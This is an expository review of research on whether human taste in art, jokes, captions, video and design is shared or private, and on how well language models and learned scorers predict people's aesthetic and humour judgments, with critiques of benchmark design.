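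In a second experiment, the same people rated both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They agreed with one another more about the landscapes, and were again equally consistent in rating both. This rules out the possibility that the landscape raters happened to be more like-minded.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that people process natural things such as faces and landscapes similarly because these things matter to everyone in similar ways. In their view, art and architecture don't have this uniform importance, so each person's experience has more influence. Earlier research had found that people of different cultures tend to prefer symmetrical faces and generally like landscapes with open views and water, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018).

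There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The first is Hönekopp's point about the choice of images. The correlation of 0.40 between his raters implies a correlation of about 0.63 between one person's ratings and a large group's average, well below the 0.85 for faces here. The most likely reason for the gap is that one set of faces varied more in attractiveness than the other. If the choice of images can make that much difference within one category, it could also explain some of the difference between categories.

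The other reason is that the distinction between natural and man-made didn't predict agreement well for voices. Bruder and colleagues had 22 trained singers perform the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speak the words as if to an adult and as if to a baby. Sixty-two listeners rated all 330 recordings twice. The researchers expected listeners to agree most about lullabies, which are found in many cultures, and least about opera, a specialised technique. Agreement with the average was 0.51 for lullabies and 0.49 for opera, which were statistically equivalent, and 0.40 for pop. They also expected equal agreement about the two kinds of speech, but it was 0.54 for speech to babies and 0.36 for speech to adults.

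We know more about whether taste in art is unusually private than about why. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to 95 women who each rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. The private share was much higher for the artworks. A twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, found no sign that genes affect how typical a person's taste in abstract images is. The differences seemed to come only from environment, including the environment that twins share. If that's right, a model might learn something about a person's taste in abstract art from their upbringing and experience.

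### Agreeing that something is a joke

People can recognise a joke without finding it funny, which allows a comparison that pictures don't. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, based a public competition, HaHackathon, on this difference. They collected 10,000 short texts, 8,000 from Twitter and 2,000 from a collection of jokes. Twenty Americans judged each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70.

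Raters first said whether a text was meant to be humorous. Those who said yes rated how funny it was from 1 to 5, or chose "I don't get it", which counted as 0. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.736 on whether a text was meant to be humorous, 0.518 on how offensive it was, and 0.124 on how funny it was.

The best of 58 computer systems matched the majority's answer to the first question on 98.2% of the test texts. But this question only tests whether a system can recognise a genre, and a joke with a set-up and a punchline is easy to recognise even if nobody finds it funny.

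The next task was to predict the average funniness rating. The best system had a typical error of about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 5. Even a perfect model would have made errors, because the average of 20 ratings depends on which 20 people the researchers recruited. For a text with the median amount of disagreement, this alone produces a typical error of about 0.30, or somewhat more if fewer than 20 people rated it. So the best system had less room for improvement than an error of 0.50 suggests.

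The systems did much worse at predicting which jokes would divide people. Meaney and colleagues labelled a joke controversial if its ratings varied more than those of the median joke in the training data. They ranked the 36 entries by F1, a score that rewards finding the controversial jokes and penalises false alarms. The winner scored 0.630, but labelling every joke controversial would have scored 0.624, and five teams got exactly that score. The winner's accuracy was 49.4%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

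The labels for whether a joke divided people were unreliable, so these results don't show that a joke's wording is useless for predicting this. With 20 ratings per joke, the average is fairly stable but the spread isn't, and splitting the jokes at the median put many of them close to the line. A second panel of 20 might well have given a lot of them the opposite label. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how far these systems were below the highest score possible with such labels.

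The spread also mixes private taste with noise, because each person rated a joke only once. Some jokes may have looked controversial because people have different senses of humour, and others because a few raters weren't paying attention. A model might learn to predict the first kind of disagreement, but it would be unlikely to predict the second.

Ratings from smaller panels are less reliable. In *SemEval-2020 Task 7*, Hossain, Krumm and colleagues (2020) asked people to make news headlines funny by changing one word, such as "interview" to "wrestle" in a headline about a CNN presenter and a politician. Five judges rated each headline. If two judges correlated at 0.3, the average of five would have a reliability of 0.68, compared with 0.90 for twenty. The best system picked the higher-rated of two edits 67.4% of the time, but some of its apparent mistakes may have been on pairs that another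 five judges would have put in the opposite order. Without a human ceiling for comparison, it is similarly hard to assess predictions of the winning joke in a card game.

### What the laboratory leaves out

To compare people's tastes, researchers try to give everyone the same experience, which removes much of what affects enjoyment outside the study. Bruder and colleagues played clips of five to nine seconds, sung or spoken in Portuguese, to listeners in a German laboratory. A parent hearing a lullaby at bedtime, or an opera lover who has waited months to hear a famous soprano, might react very differently to the same voice.

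Meaney and colleagues removed tweets about American politics, the pandemic and television characters, because topical jokes are hard to understand later. That was sensible for a dataset meant to last, but it excluded many of the jokes whose success depends most on the occasion. The raters were also paid strangers, whereas a comedian's followers already like her and may know that she's making fun of something she said last week.

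Other people also affect how someone responds to a joke or artwork. A joke that gets a rating of 2 from someone alone at a computer might do well in a room where everybody else is laughing. Seeing what others have chosen can have a large effect on sales, and ratings that people give separately don't measure that effect.

Repeating the ratings doesn't solve this. If someone gives the same answers in a similar room a week later, that shows only that her taste is stable in that setting. She might love a song at a party and hate it on the train to work. Her taste could therefore look consistent in a laboratory that never changes the setting, yet be hard for a streaming service to predict without data on where she is.

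## Prediction experiments with jokes

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by predicting the judgments of one audience in one setting. For jokes, the best record of such judgments comes from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, whose readers have rated captions online for years.

### How the contest ranks captions

Readers send in more than 6,000 captions a week, according to Zhou and colleagues. Visitors to a voting page rate captions as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", and the average ratings determine the week's ranking. This ranking measures how much visitors like the captions and is separate from the final vote, in which readers choose among the editors' three finalists.

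No visitor will read 6,000 captions, so a program chooses which ones each visitor sees. It uses a bandit algorithm, which shows a caption more often if its early ratings are good. Most ratings therefore go to captions with a chance of finishing near the top, and the ranking is less reliable further down. Spangher and colleagues used the same data to look for popular captions that the editors had passed over, and considered only those with at least five ratings. An average of five ratings could easily change with different voters, so the highest possible prediction accuracy is below 100%.

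Spangher and colleagues also tested how well a simple model could tell the editors' finalists from other entries in these data. Given a random finalist and a random other entry, the model scored the finalist higher 99.6% of the time, which is implausibly often. The finalists had come from the magazine's own system and the other entries from a research platform, and the model was picking up differences in formatting. Once Spangher and colleagues removed those differences, the figure fell to 73%.

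Hessel and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, used the contest to test the language models of their day. Zhou and colleagues report that the best of these models, including versions of GPT-4, picked the more popular of two captions about 67% of the time, and that human experts did much better. Zhou and colleagues wanted to find out what the models were missing.

### Three ways to get a caption wrong

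The researchers used 379 contests, 279 for training and 100 for testing, and made two kinds of preference pair for each cartoon. In a wide pair, one caption came from ranks 1–10 and the other from ranks 1000–1009. In a close pair, the captions came from ranks 30–39 and 300–309. Even the weaker captions were fairly good for the contest. In a contest with 6,000 entries, rank 1000 is in the top sixth and rank 300 is in the top twentieth.

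A model might choose the wrong caption because it misinterprets the drawing or the joke, or because it predicts these voters' preferences poorly. Zhou and colleagues worked on each problem in turn.

They began with the written descriptions of the cartoons, which GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used, read to choose between captions. Another run of GPT-4o had written many of these descriptions, and people who checked them found mistakes in 89 of the 379. In one cartoon, two snakes meet in the grass, and the tail of a half-swallowed animal hangs out of one snake's mouth. GPT-4o had described a turtle and a snake, mistaking the tail for the turtle's tongue. Correcting the descriptions raised its accuracy on wide pairs from 70% to 73%.

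To help GPT-4o choose between captions, Zhou and colleagues gave it a written explanation of why each one was funny. Explanations that GPT-4o had written itself lowered its accuracy to 71%. Explanations from o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, raised it to 76%. A humour expert thought that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, so the researchers were puzzled that good explanations helped so little. This may be partly because the request for each explanation introduced the caption as the winning one and asked why it was funny. A capable model can usually find something good to say about the thousandth-best caption too.

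The nine personas described in the first section raised GPT-4o's accuracy by at most three percentage points on a 200-pair subset of the test. They had inconsistent effects on other models, and all nine lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. One persona asked the model to be Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest, but it did not change GPT-4o's score of 73.5%. Mankoff himself scored about 85% when he took the test.

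Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. The examples were 5,580 pairs of captions, twenty for each training cartoon, and the model learned to name the caption voters had ranked higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method got right.

| Method | Wide pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, prompting only | 67.3 | 53.9 |
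| o1, prompting only | 69 | 58 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned, no explanations | 79.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Five experts, average | 78 | 61.6 |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84 | 66 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68 |

The prompted GPT-4o in the table had the best persona, five worked examples and o1-preview's explanations. Fine-tuning added another 15 points on wide pairs. Even without the explanations, the fine-tuned model beat the prompted one by 12 points, so most of the improvement came from the votes.

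The gain looks smaller when compared with the 76.5% that GPT-4o reached with its best persona on the 200-pair subset. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why prompting did so much better there than on the full test. The full test is the fairer comparison because both versions of the model were tested on the same pairs, about 1,000 of each kind.

Correcting the descriptions helped even less after fine-tuning, raising accuracy only from 81.3% to 82.4%. Perhaps most of the mistakes were too small to spoil the joke. Or perhaps the model had learned what popular captions sound like and made little use of the drawing, which Hessel and colleagues' caption-only model couldn't use at all. Training another version without the descriptions would help show which explanation is right.

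Zhou and colleagues also divided the contests at random, so the test cartoons came from the same years as the training cartoons. A magazine would have to predict next month's votes from past ones, which could be harder if readers' tastes change.

Still, the result on wide pairs is much too large to be luck. A model can learn a known audience's average choice from that audience's votes, and prompting predicted that choice much less well. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) reports the same pattern with written jokes, where models trained on people's choices predicted them more reliably than a language model that was only asked which joke was better.

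### Did the model beat the experts?

Zhou and colleagues recruited five well-known people associated with the contest, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. The experts were busy, so they judged only 50 wide pairs and 50 close pairs. With so few pairs, an expert's score would typically differ from their true accuracy by five or six points by chance (the standard error).

The paper is inconsistent about how the model compares with the best expert, its co-author Mankoff. Zhou and colleagues write in the caption of their results table that the model outperforms him, but in the main text they write that it falls slightly short. The scores, 82.4% for the model and 85.3% for Mankoff, support the main text. Mankoff's exact score of 85.33% is odd, though, because any score on 50 pairs would be a whole, even percentage. His score and the margin of error printed beside it both fit 128 right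 answers out of 150, so he may have judged more pairs than the paper describes. Even with 150 pairs, a three-point gap is too small to show which of them was better.

The experts also chose the caption they personally found funnier and were marked wrong whenever the crowd disagreed, whereas the model had trained on thousands of the crowd's choices and only had to predict more of them. Its score is good evidence that it learned what this crowd likes, but it doesn't show that it judges humour better than a cartoon editor, whose taste may differ from the crowd's for good reasons.

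Close pairs were hard for both the fine-tuned model, which got 63.2% of them right, and the experts, whose majority vote got 66% right. Captions at ranks 30 and 300 may be almost equally popular, and some of those pairs might switch order if the magazine ran the vote again. Nobody has measured how many would, so the gap between 63.2% and the highest possible accuracy is unknown.

### Newer models on the same task

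*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* reports later scores on both kinds of pair. With prompting alone, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, got 69.1% of wide pairs and 54.6% of close pairs right. These scores are no better than o1's in Zhou and colleagues' table, although o3 had to look at the cartoon instead of reading a corrected description. o3 correctly identified which of five captions belonged to a cartoon 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was evidently much better at matching jokes to pictures than at predicting which of two jokes readers would prefer.

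In the same paper, Vural and colleagues also trained models to make these predictions. They first trained each model on commentary by expert caption writers, then on worked examples that explained what was odd in the drawing and how the caption made sense of it. Finally, they rewarded the model for right answers, with extra reward for reasoning that referred to the drawing and followed the experts' advice on style. Their largest model improved from 53.7% to 62.6% on wide pairs but only from 50.3% to 50.9% on close ones, which is barely better than guessing. Asking models without this training to reason step by step did not consistently help.

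We can't tell exactly why this training worked less well than Zhou and colleagues' method, because the two teams started from different models and gave them different information about the cartoons. The general-purpose models that Vural and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

Surprisingly, Vural and colleagues' 21 non-expert participants agreed with the crowd on only 54.7% of wide pairs, far below the 78% that Zhou and colleagues' experts averaged. The participants may have had little in common with the magazine's voters. If so, a model could predict the voters' preferences correctly four times in five and still be nearly useless for predicting what one of these participants would choose.

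### Choosing one card for one player

The party game Cards Against Humanity has been used to test predictions of what individuals find funny. Players complete a sentence on a black card with a phrase from a white card, often with obscene results. In the one-player version on the publisher's website, the player sees a black card and ten white cards and picks the funniest white card. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) sampled 4,947 rounds of this version played between November 2023 and April 2025. It excluded rounds shorter than ten seconds, in which the player may not have read the cards, and rounds longer than two minutes.

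Five models played the same rounds: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards in a different order each time. The models picked the same card as the player between 13% and 18% of the time, and Claude matched most often. Random guessing would match 10% of the time.

A far simpler method did better. Fettach and colleagues counted how often each white card had won in 84,110 other rounds, then picked whichever of the ten had won most often. This method ignores the black card, so it can't consider how the two cards work together as a joke, but it was right 19.1% of the time. A statistical model that also used the text of both cards was right 19.8% of the time.

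These figures aren't directly comparable with the 82.4% for captions, so they don't show that models understand cartoons much better than rude party games. Guessing is right half the time with two captions but only a tenth of the time with ten cards. The caption model also had to predict a crowd's average opinion, whereas the card models had to predict one person's choice.

Fettach and colleagues had only one player's choice for each round, so they couldn't measure how often players agree. Suppose 25% of players would pick one of the ten cards, 15% would pick another, and 7.5% would pick each of the other eight. The best possible guess would be right 25% of the time, but two players would pick the same card only 13% of the time. A model that scored 18% would then predict a player's choice better than another player's pick would, but still fall well short of the best possible score. The actual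 best possible score must be at least about 20%, since the statistical model reached that, but it could be 21% or 50%.

In a study of joke originality published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor* (Miller, Amir and colleagues, 2026), Amir, Ngo and colleagues compared a formula's scores with the ratings of three professional comedians. The correlation was only 0.40, but the comedians disagreed with one another so much that the formula accounted for 82% of the variance that any method could have predicted.

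The card models agreed with each other more often than with the players. Pairs of models picked the same card between 21% and 45% of the time. Some of this agreement came from preferences for certain card positions and topics rather than a shared sense of humour. DeepSeek picked the third card unusually often, and Grok the last. All the models except GPT-5.2 also chose more cards about bodily functions and sex than people did, and all five chose fewer about politics or identity. Using only a card's position and topics, Fettach and colleagues could predict Grok's pick 36% of the time.

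The test may understate what the models can do. Fettach and colleagues had them answer without reasoning first. When a black card had two blanks, the model filled only one, so it couldn't find a joke that depended on both. None of the five models was fine-tuned on players' choices, the method that had worked for captions. The result shows that capable models don't predict these players' taste well without being trained on it. It's still unclear whether they could learn it, and the statistical model's small gain from using the cards' text isn't encouraging.

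### From one kind of joke to another

If models need an audience's votes, it matters how well what they learn from some jokes applies to others. Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025), in *One Joke to Rule them All?*, tested this with an easier task, distinguishing jokes from other texts. They used four collections of jokes, each paired with serious texts for contrast: funny questions about Amazon products, dad jokes from Reddit, satirical headlines from *The Onion*, and one-liners. They trained two fairly small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on one collection at a time and tested them on all four.

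The models were right 87% to 97% of the time on the kind of humour they had trained on and 51% to 75% of the time on other kinds, where guessing would give 50%. Mistral reached 75% on satirical headlines after training on Amazon questions, but 51% on dad jokes after training on one-liners. Training on several collections at once, with the same total number of examples, raised scores on unfamiliar humour by about two to four points.

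Dad jokes were the hardest to transfer to, probably because of how their serious versions were made. For one-liners, the serious texts included proverbs and news headlines, which a model can often recognise by their style. Reddit's dad jokes had no serious counterparts, so Turgeman and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo remove the humour from jokes with as few changes as possible. "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose" became "Why can't milk containers move? They lack appendages." Both versions sound like jokes, so a model that has only learned what jokes sound like can't tell them apart.

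This is close to the test that Sibley's argument requires, in which a small change ruins the joke. Models trained on dad jokes got 93% or 94% right, but they may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's prose, because people wrote all the real jokes and GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the spoiled ones. Models trained on other humour scored much lower, between 51% and 65%, and this problem doesn't affect their scores.

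Turgeman and colleagues chose models that did badly at these tasks before training, to leave room for improvement. Stronger models might transfer better. The study also didn't test whether the models could predict which of two jokes people preferred, so it can't show whether taste transfers, though it gives some reason to doubt it. If learning to recognise one kind of joke helps only modestly with recognising another, a model trained on *New Yorker* captions may not be much use for predicting what people like on Reddit.

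A transcript of a joke leaves out parts of the performance, such as the comedian's movements, that could help predict laughter. In the same workshop proceedings, Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues analysed 90 filmed stand-up specials, using software to detect laughter and track the comedians' bodies. They sorted the material into 24 topics and found that audiences laughed more during topics in which the comedians moved less, with a correlation of −0.75. They suggest that comedians go still before a punchline. But the correlation is based on only 24 topic averages, so it can't show that standing still makes any particular joke funnier. Comedians may simply move less when they talk about the subjects that get the most laughs.

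### Automated judges of humour

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) built a public ranking this way. Nine models wrote jokes for the same 700 prompts, with one set made up of news headlines and the other ranging from everyday situations to abstract ideas. For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compared every pair of jokes, for a total of 25,200 comparisons. Ajayi and Mitra then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the wins and losses into a score for each model. GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts. Llama ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine, so it showed no obvious favouritism towards them.

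Ajayi and Mitra repeated the comparisons with a second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. The two judges' rankings of the nine models had a Kendall correlation of 0.889, meaning they put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. The judges agreed on individual jokes 82.9% of the time.

That stability is less impressive given that Ajayi and Mitra chose their procedure partly because it gave stable results. They report that no language model judged humour reliably by default. Some gave nearly everything the same score, and others favoured jokes by related models. So they tried various combinations of judges and instructions and dropped those that gave unstable or biased rankings. Two judges can also agree because they share a bias.

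Checking whether the ranking reflects what people find funny requires human judges. Three annotators compared jokes in 90 pairs. Their agreement with one another was 0.416, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adding Llama as a fourth judge left it almost unchanged at 0.432. On these pairs, Llama therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed among themselves. This is evidence in favour of using Llama as a judge, but the 90 comparisons were spread over 36 pairs of models, far too few to produce a human ranking, so it is unknown whether people would have put the nine models in the same order.

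In *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, Agrawal and Mamidi had five versions of the Qwen3 language model write jokes on 50 themes. The versions ranged from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An automated judge ranked them in exact order of size, but human annotators found no significant difference overall.

A ranking that matches model size exactly would come up by chance only once in 120 tries, so the judge was probably responding to something that changes with size, possibly funniness. Agrawal and Mamidi found that people significantly preferred the largest model (p = 0.039) when they looked only at themes on which the annotators agreed. Larger models may be a little funnier, with disagreement between annotators usually hiding the difference. This evidence is weak, because 0.039 is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05 and comes from a selected part of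 the data.

The judge could also have been responding to the length of the jokes or the order in which it saw them. Agrawal and Mamidi found that both affected its verdicts much more than they affected people's. If the larger models wrote longer jokes, a preference for length could produce a perfect ranking by size even if all the jokes were equally funny. Even if the judge ranked the models correctly, it made the differences between them look much clearer than they were to the annotators. Most people may not notice the improvement, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for the largest model.

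HumorRank's judge may still be right about which models are strongest and weakest. GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons and the weakest model about 6%, and people might well notice a gap that wide. The order in the middle of the table is more doubtful, because several models there won between 40% and 60% of their comparisons and a small bias in the judge could change their order. To check the ranking, Ajayi and Mitra would need many more votes from people whose sense of humour they want the table to reflect. With a few thousand such votes, they could also train the judge on them, as Zhou and colleagues did with captions, and would have less need to search for the right prompt.

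## Prediction experiments with pictures, music and prose

A computer can measure more in a painting than in a caption. A program can work out how bright a canvas is, how much of it is blue and how many edges cross it, without identifying what the painting shows. Psychologists have tested how well such measurements predict which pictures people like.

### From features to ratings

The usual method is a weighted sum. Researchers describe each picture with a list of numbers, one for each feature, and find the weights that best reproduce people's ratings. Suppose they arrive at this formula, with every feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

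rating = 2 + 1.5 × contrast + 1 × warmth − 0.5 × clutter

A painting with a contrast of 0.8, a warmth of 0.6 and a clutter of 0.4 gets a score of 2 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 3.6. Shared taste shows up as weights that work for nearly everyone, but private taste can require a different set. For example, someone who dislikes warm colours would need a negative weight for warmth.

In *Image Feature Types and Their Predictions of Aesthetic Preference and Naturalness*, Ibarra, Kardan and colleagues (2017) distinguish low-level features, such as edges and colours, from high-level features that carry meaning, such as the objects in a scene. They describe an earlier model that used only low-level features to predict how 52 people rated 307 natural and urban scenes. According to *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences*, researchers studying art have also looked at symmetry,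 edge density and self-similarity, in which parts of an image resemble the whole.

In 2021 Kiyohito Iigaya, John O'Doherty and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used both kinds of feature to predict how much volunteers liked paintings. A weighted sum of the features predicted a person's ratings from that person's other ratings. It also predicted the ratings of people whose answers were not used to set the weights.

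They then examined a convolutional neural network, a program that processes an image in layers, each computing new measurements from those of the layer before. It had been trained only to recognise objects, without any ratings, but the features that predict liking still emerged in its layers, building up from simple to complex. Learning to recognise objects apparently gives a network much of what it needs to predict whether people will like a painting.

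Caltech reports that a network trained directly on the ratings, without a list of features, was about as accurate as the weighted sum. This could mean that the researchers had chosen their features well, or that both methods missed the same things. The weighted sum fitted to paintings also predicted which photographs the volunteers would like. The humour models that Turgeman and colleagues tested transferred much less well, perhaps because paintings and photographs share colour and composition, while puns and satirical headlines may share very little.

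In Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, O'Doherty says that the method predicted ratings across people but failed to explain some preferences peculiar to each individual. He suggests that these may depend on what a painting means or on the viewer's past experience, neither of which a measurement of contrast can capture. This fits the rating studies, in which private taste accounted for much of people's responses to art.

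The same team later combined its models with brain scans. It reported evidence that the brain also computes a picture's appeal by weighting and adding low-level and high-level features, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Creates Your Taste in Art*.

Taste in films is also partly shared and partly private. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used visual features to predict how beautiful viewers found each moment of two films, *Home* and *Loving Vincent*. Models fitted to some viewers predicted other viewers' ratings, and models fitted to one film predicted ratings of the other. But predictions across viewers were less accurate for *Loving Vincent*, the more artistic film, much as Vessel and colleagues found that people agreed less about artworks than about landscapes.

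Meanwhile, computer scientists were collecting ratings of photographs on a larger scale, and released well-known datasets in 2012 and 2016. Early scorers reduced a picture's appeal to a single number, according to *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the LAION Aesthetic Predictor of 2022, was trained to predict human ratings using measurements from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Developers have used its scores as a training target for image and video generators. It takes little computing power to run, but a low score doesn't show whether the problem is the lighting, the composition or something else.

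### Judging creativity, video and design

Newer AI judges are usually built on models that take in both pictures and text. One is CREward, which Jiyeon Han and colleagues trained to score the creativity of computer-generated objects. For each kind of object, the five design-trained judges mentioned earlier compared 100 pairs drawn from 25 pictures. In each pair, they chose the more creative picture overall and, separately, the more creative shape, material and surface texture.

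Han and colleagues trained CREward on labels that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, gave to 5,000 other pairs, not on these people's judgments. The table gives correlations between rankings. The column comparing one judge with the other four is estimated as before and is the fairer standard for a model.

| Kind of creativity | Two judges | One judge and the other four | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 | CREward |
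|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Gemini did about as well as a typical judge on shape and material, but worse on overall creativity. Its rankings for shape and for overall creativity were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for people. It may be better at judging one aspect at a time than at weighing the aspects against each other as designers do.

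CREward matched people better than Gemma did in every row, although it was trained only on Gemma's labels. This is possibly because fitting a single score to thousands of labels averages out some of Gemma's mistakes. With only 25 pictures of each object, the smaller differences could also be due to chance. Han and colleagues warn that CREward rewards novelty more than value, and can give a high score to a picture that hardly makes sense as the object it is meant to show.

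Yujin Han and colleagues trained their judge, AesRM, on people's choices between video clips. They gave about 20,000 written requests to four video generators, and experts picked the best and worst of the four clips for each request, guided by 15 criteria such as colour, camera angle and sharpness. They used about 19,000 of these pairs for training and 2,500 for testing. The better version of AesRM chose the experts' favourite 69.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the best older scorer, the LAION predictor.

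The base model, InternVL 3.5, scored 59.7% before this training, which added about ten points. Roughly two of those came from a preliminary stage that taught the model to recognise features such as exposure and centred composition. General-purpose models were surprisingly bad at this, and InternVL had named the type of composition correctly only about 20% of the time. The caption results were similar, in that correcting misread drawings helped a little and learning from voters' choices helped much more.

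It's hard to say how good 69.4% is, because the main results don't include how often two experts agreed about the same clips. This version of AesRM also reversed its verdict on 21% of the test pairs when the order of the two clips was swapped. It must be right in one order and wrong in the other on those pairs, so it averages 50% on them and can't exceed about 89% over both orders, even if experts always agreed.

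AesRM also did much worse on VideoGen-RewardBench, where other people had judged visual quality rather than these 15 criteria. It was right 59.7% of the time, excluding ties. A rival called VideoAlign scored 75.3% there but only 52.9% on AesRM's test. Each did best on the test its own developers had worked on, so a model that predicts one group's preferences can't be assumed to predict another's. AesRM did come first on two other collections of human preferences, though by only 0.2 percentage points on one of them.

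*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, to write a brief for each of 403 works that had won design awards, such as a request for a poster announcing a swimming parade in Vienna. Six image generators each produced a design from every brief. The same language model then scored these designs and the winning works on five qualities, without being told which were which. No human judgments of the generated designs were available to compare with the model's scores.

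ArtArk was the only generator with a higher average score than the award winners. It scored 79.6 out of 100 on posters, compared with their 78.3, and led by 0.4 points on the other designs. Every generator scored below the winners for originality, but on posters every generator scored above them for visual organisation. Generated posters may be tidy and unoriginal, or the judge may reward tidiness and penalise designers for breaking the rules on purpose.

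The award juries can't settle this, since they chose among human entries and never saw the generated ones. For the swimming parade, the model judge gave the winning poster 67 and ArtArk's 82.5. A panel of designers could have said whether they agreed. Chen and colleagues preferred a model because designers are expensive and subjective, but a model's scores, though repeatable, aren't necessarily less subjective.

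The ranking also depends on the weight given to originality, which is 30% of the total score. If that weight were more than about 43% for posters or 36% for the other designs, ArtArk would fall behind the award winners. The code is hosted on an account called ArtArk-AI, so the benchmark's makers may be connected to the winning generator.

### A test that rewarded the wrong things

Even a test with human experts can give misleading results. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened in the pilot of their own test, TasteBench. Their decision to publish the faults is more notable because they work for Chance AI, a company in this business.

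The pilot had 250 pairs. Eighty were pictures such as posters and photographs, and the rest were logos and packaging, book covers and passages, and technical work such as software diagrams. Three experts, told to ignore popularity, chose the item in each pair that was better made, more coherent and better suited to its brief. All three agreed on 247 pairs.

Wu and colleagues checked the test by applying rules that ignore quality. One rule, which always picks the first item, should be right about half the time. It was right 95.6% of the time because the people who assembled the pairs had put the better item first in nearly every pair, and in every pair outside the picture category.

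The five models answered a shuffled version of the pairs, so they couldn't benefit from the original order. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.8%. On the unshuffled list, a rule that ignored both items would have tied with Claude Sonnet 5 and beaten Qwen3-VL-8B.

Another rule used only the filenames. It picked the item whose name contained a favourable word and was right 91.2% of the time. Such clues easily enter a dataset when people save files under names like "good" or "final", and a model that receives the filename with the picture can use them. Formatting similarly revealed the answers when Spangher and colleagues first tried to separate *New Yorker* finalists from other captions.

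The remaining fault was that most pairs were too easy. All five models got every one of the 170 non-picture pairs right, and the experts had been unanimous on all of them. Always picking the first item would have scored only about 47% on the shuffled list, so position can't explain the models' result. Many pairs also had an intended answer from the start, and the experts chose it in all 225 pairs that Wu and colleagues checked. If someone deliberately pairs a good logo with a bad one, a perfect score shows only that the model can spot a bad logo, not whether it could help a designer choose between two good ones.

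The position problem is simple to fix. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that randomly swaps the order of items, and on a subset of 107 pairs it reduced the accuracy of always choosing the first item from 91.6% to 49.5%. For the filenames, they recommend removing every word that hints at the answer and then checking that a rule based on filenames does no better than chance, but they don't report doing this for the pilot.

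Cleaning the data does not make easy pairs harder. Wu and colleagues picked out the most difficult pairs afterwards, but the models still got all the non-picture ones right. Scores on the 40 hardest picture pairs fell to between 67.5% and 82.5%, though some drop was inevitable because the researchers had chosen those pairs by looking at the same models' mistakes. They conclude that the next round needs new pairs that experts find harder to decide.

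On all 80 picture pairs, the models scored between 83.8% and 91.3%. The best model judged six more pairs correctly than the worst, so the pilot can't rank the models reliably even on pictures, the only category where they differed.

### Models that agree about K-pop

When nobody has collected human verdicts, researchers sometimes test whether models agree with each other. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared songs by the same group, and 28 versions of video models compared the videos without sound. The researchers ran each comparison five times in each order and used the wins to produce a ranking.

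The audio models' rankings barely agreed. The average correlation between pairs was about 0.16, and the highest was 0.53. One model ranked Aespa's "Next Level" fourth out of 30 songs, while two others ranked it 27th. The video models' rankings agreed much more, with the published figures implying an average correlation of about 0.57. Nearly all of the video models ranked "HEYA", by the group Ive, near the top.

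The stronger agreement among the video models doesn't show that their judgments are more accurate than the audio models'. Like the models playing Cards Against Humanity, they may simply share a bias, for instance towards bright sets and fast editing. Many of these 28 models were also closely related. Twelve were versions of InternVL 3.5 in different sizes and modes, and another twelve came from the Qwen series.

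Disagreement, on the other hand, does limit accuracy. If two models rank the same songs in very different orders, they can't both be close to the order fans would choose. For m models whose rankings correlate at r on average, their average correlation with any other ranking is at most

√((1 + (m − 1) × r) / m)

With six audio models and an r of 0.16, the models' average correlation with K-pop fans' opinions of these songs can't exceed about 0.55, whatever those opinions are. For the video models the maximum is about 0.77. The same limit applies to negative correlations, so the true figure could be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.77, and the video models' judgments might be largely similar to the fans' or almost the opposite.

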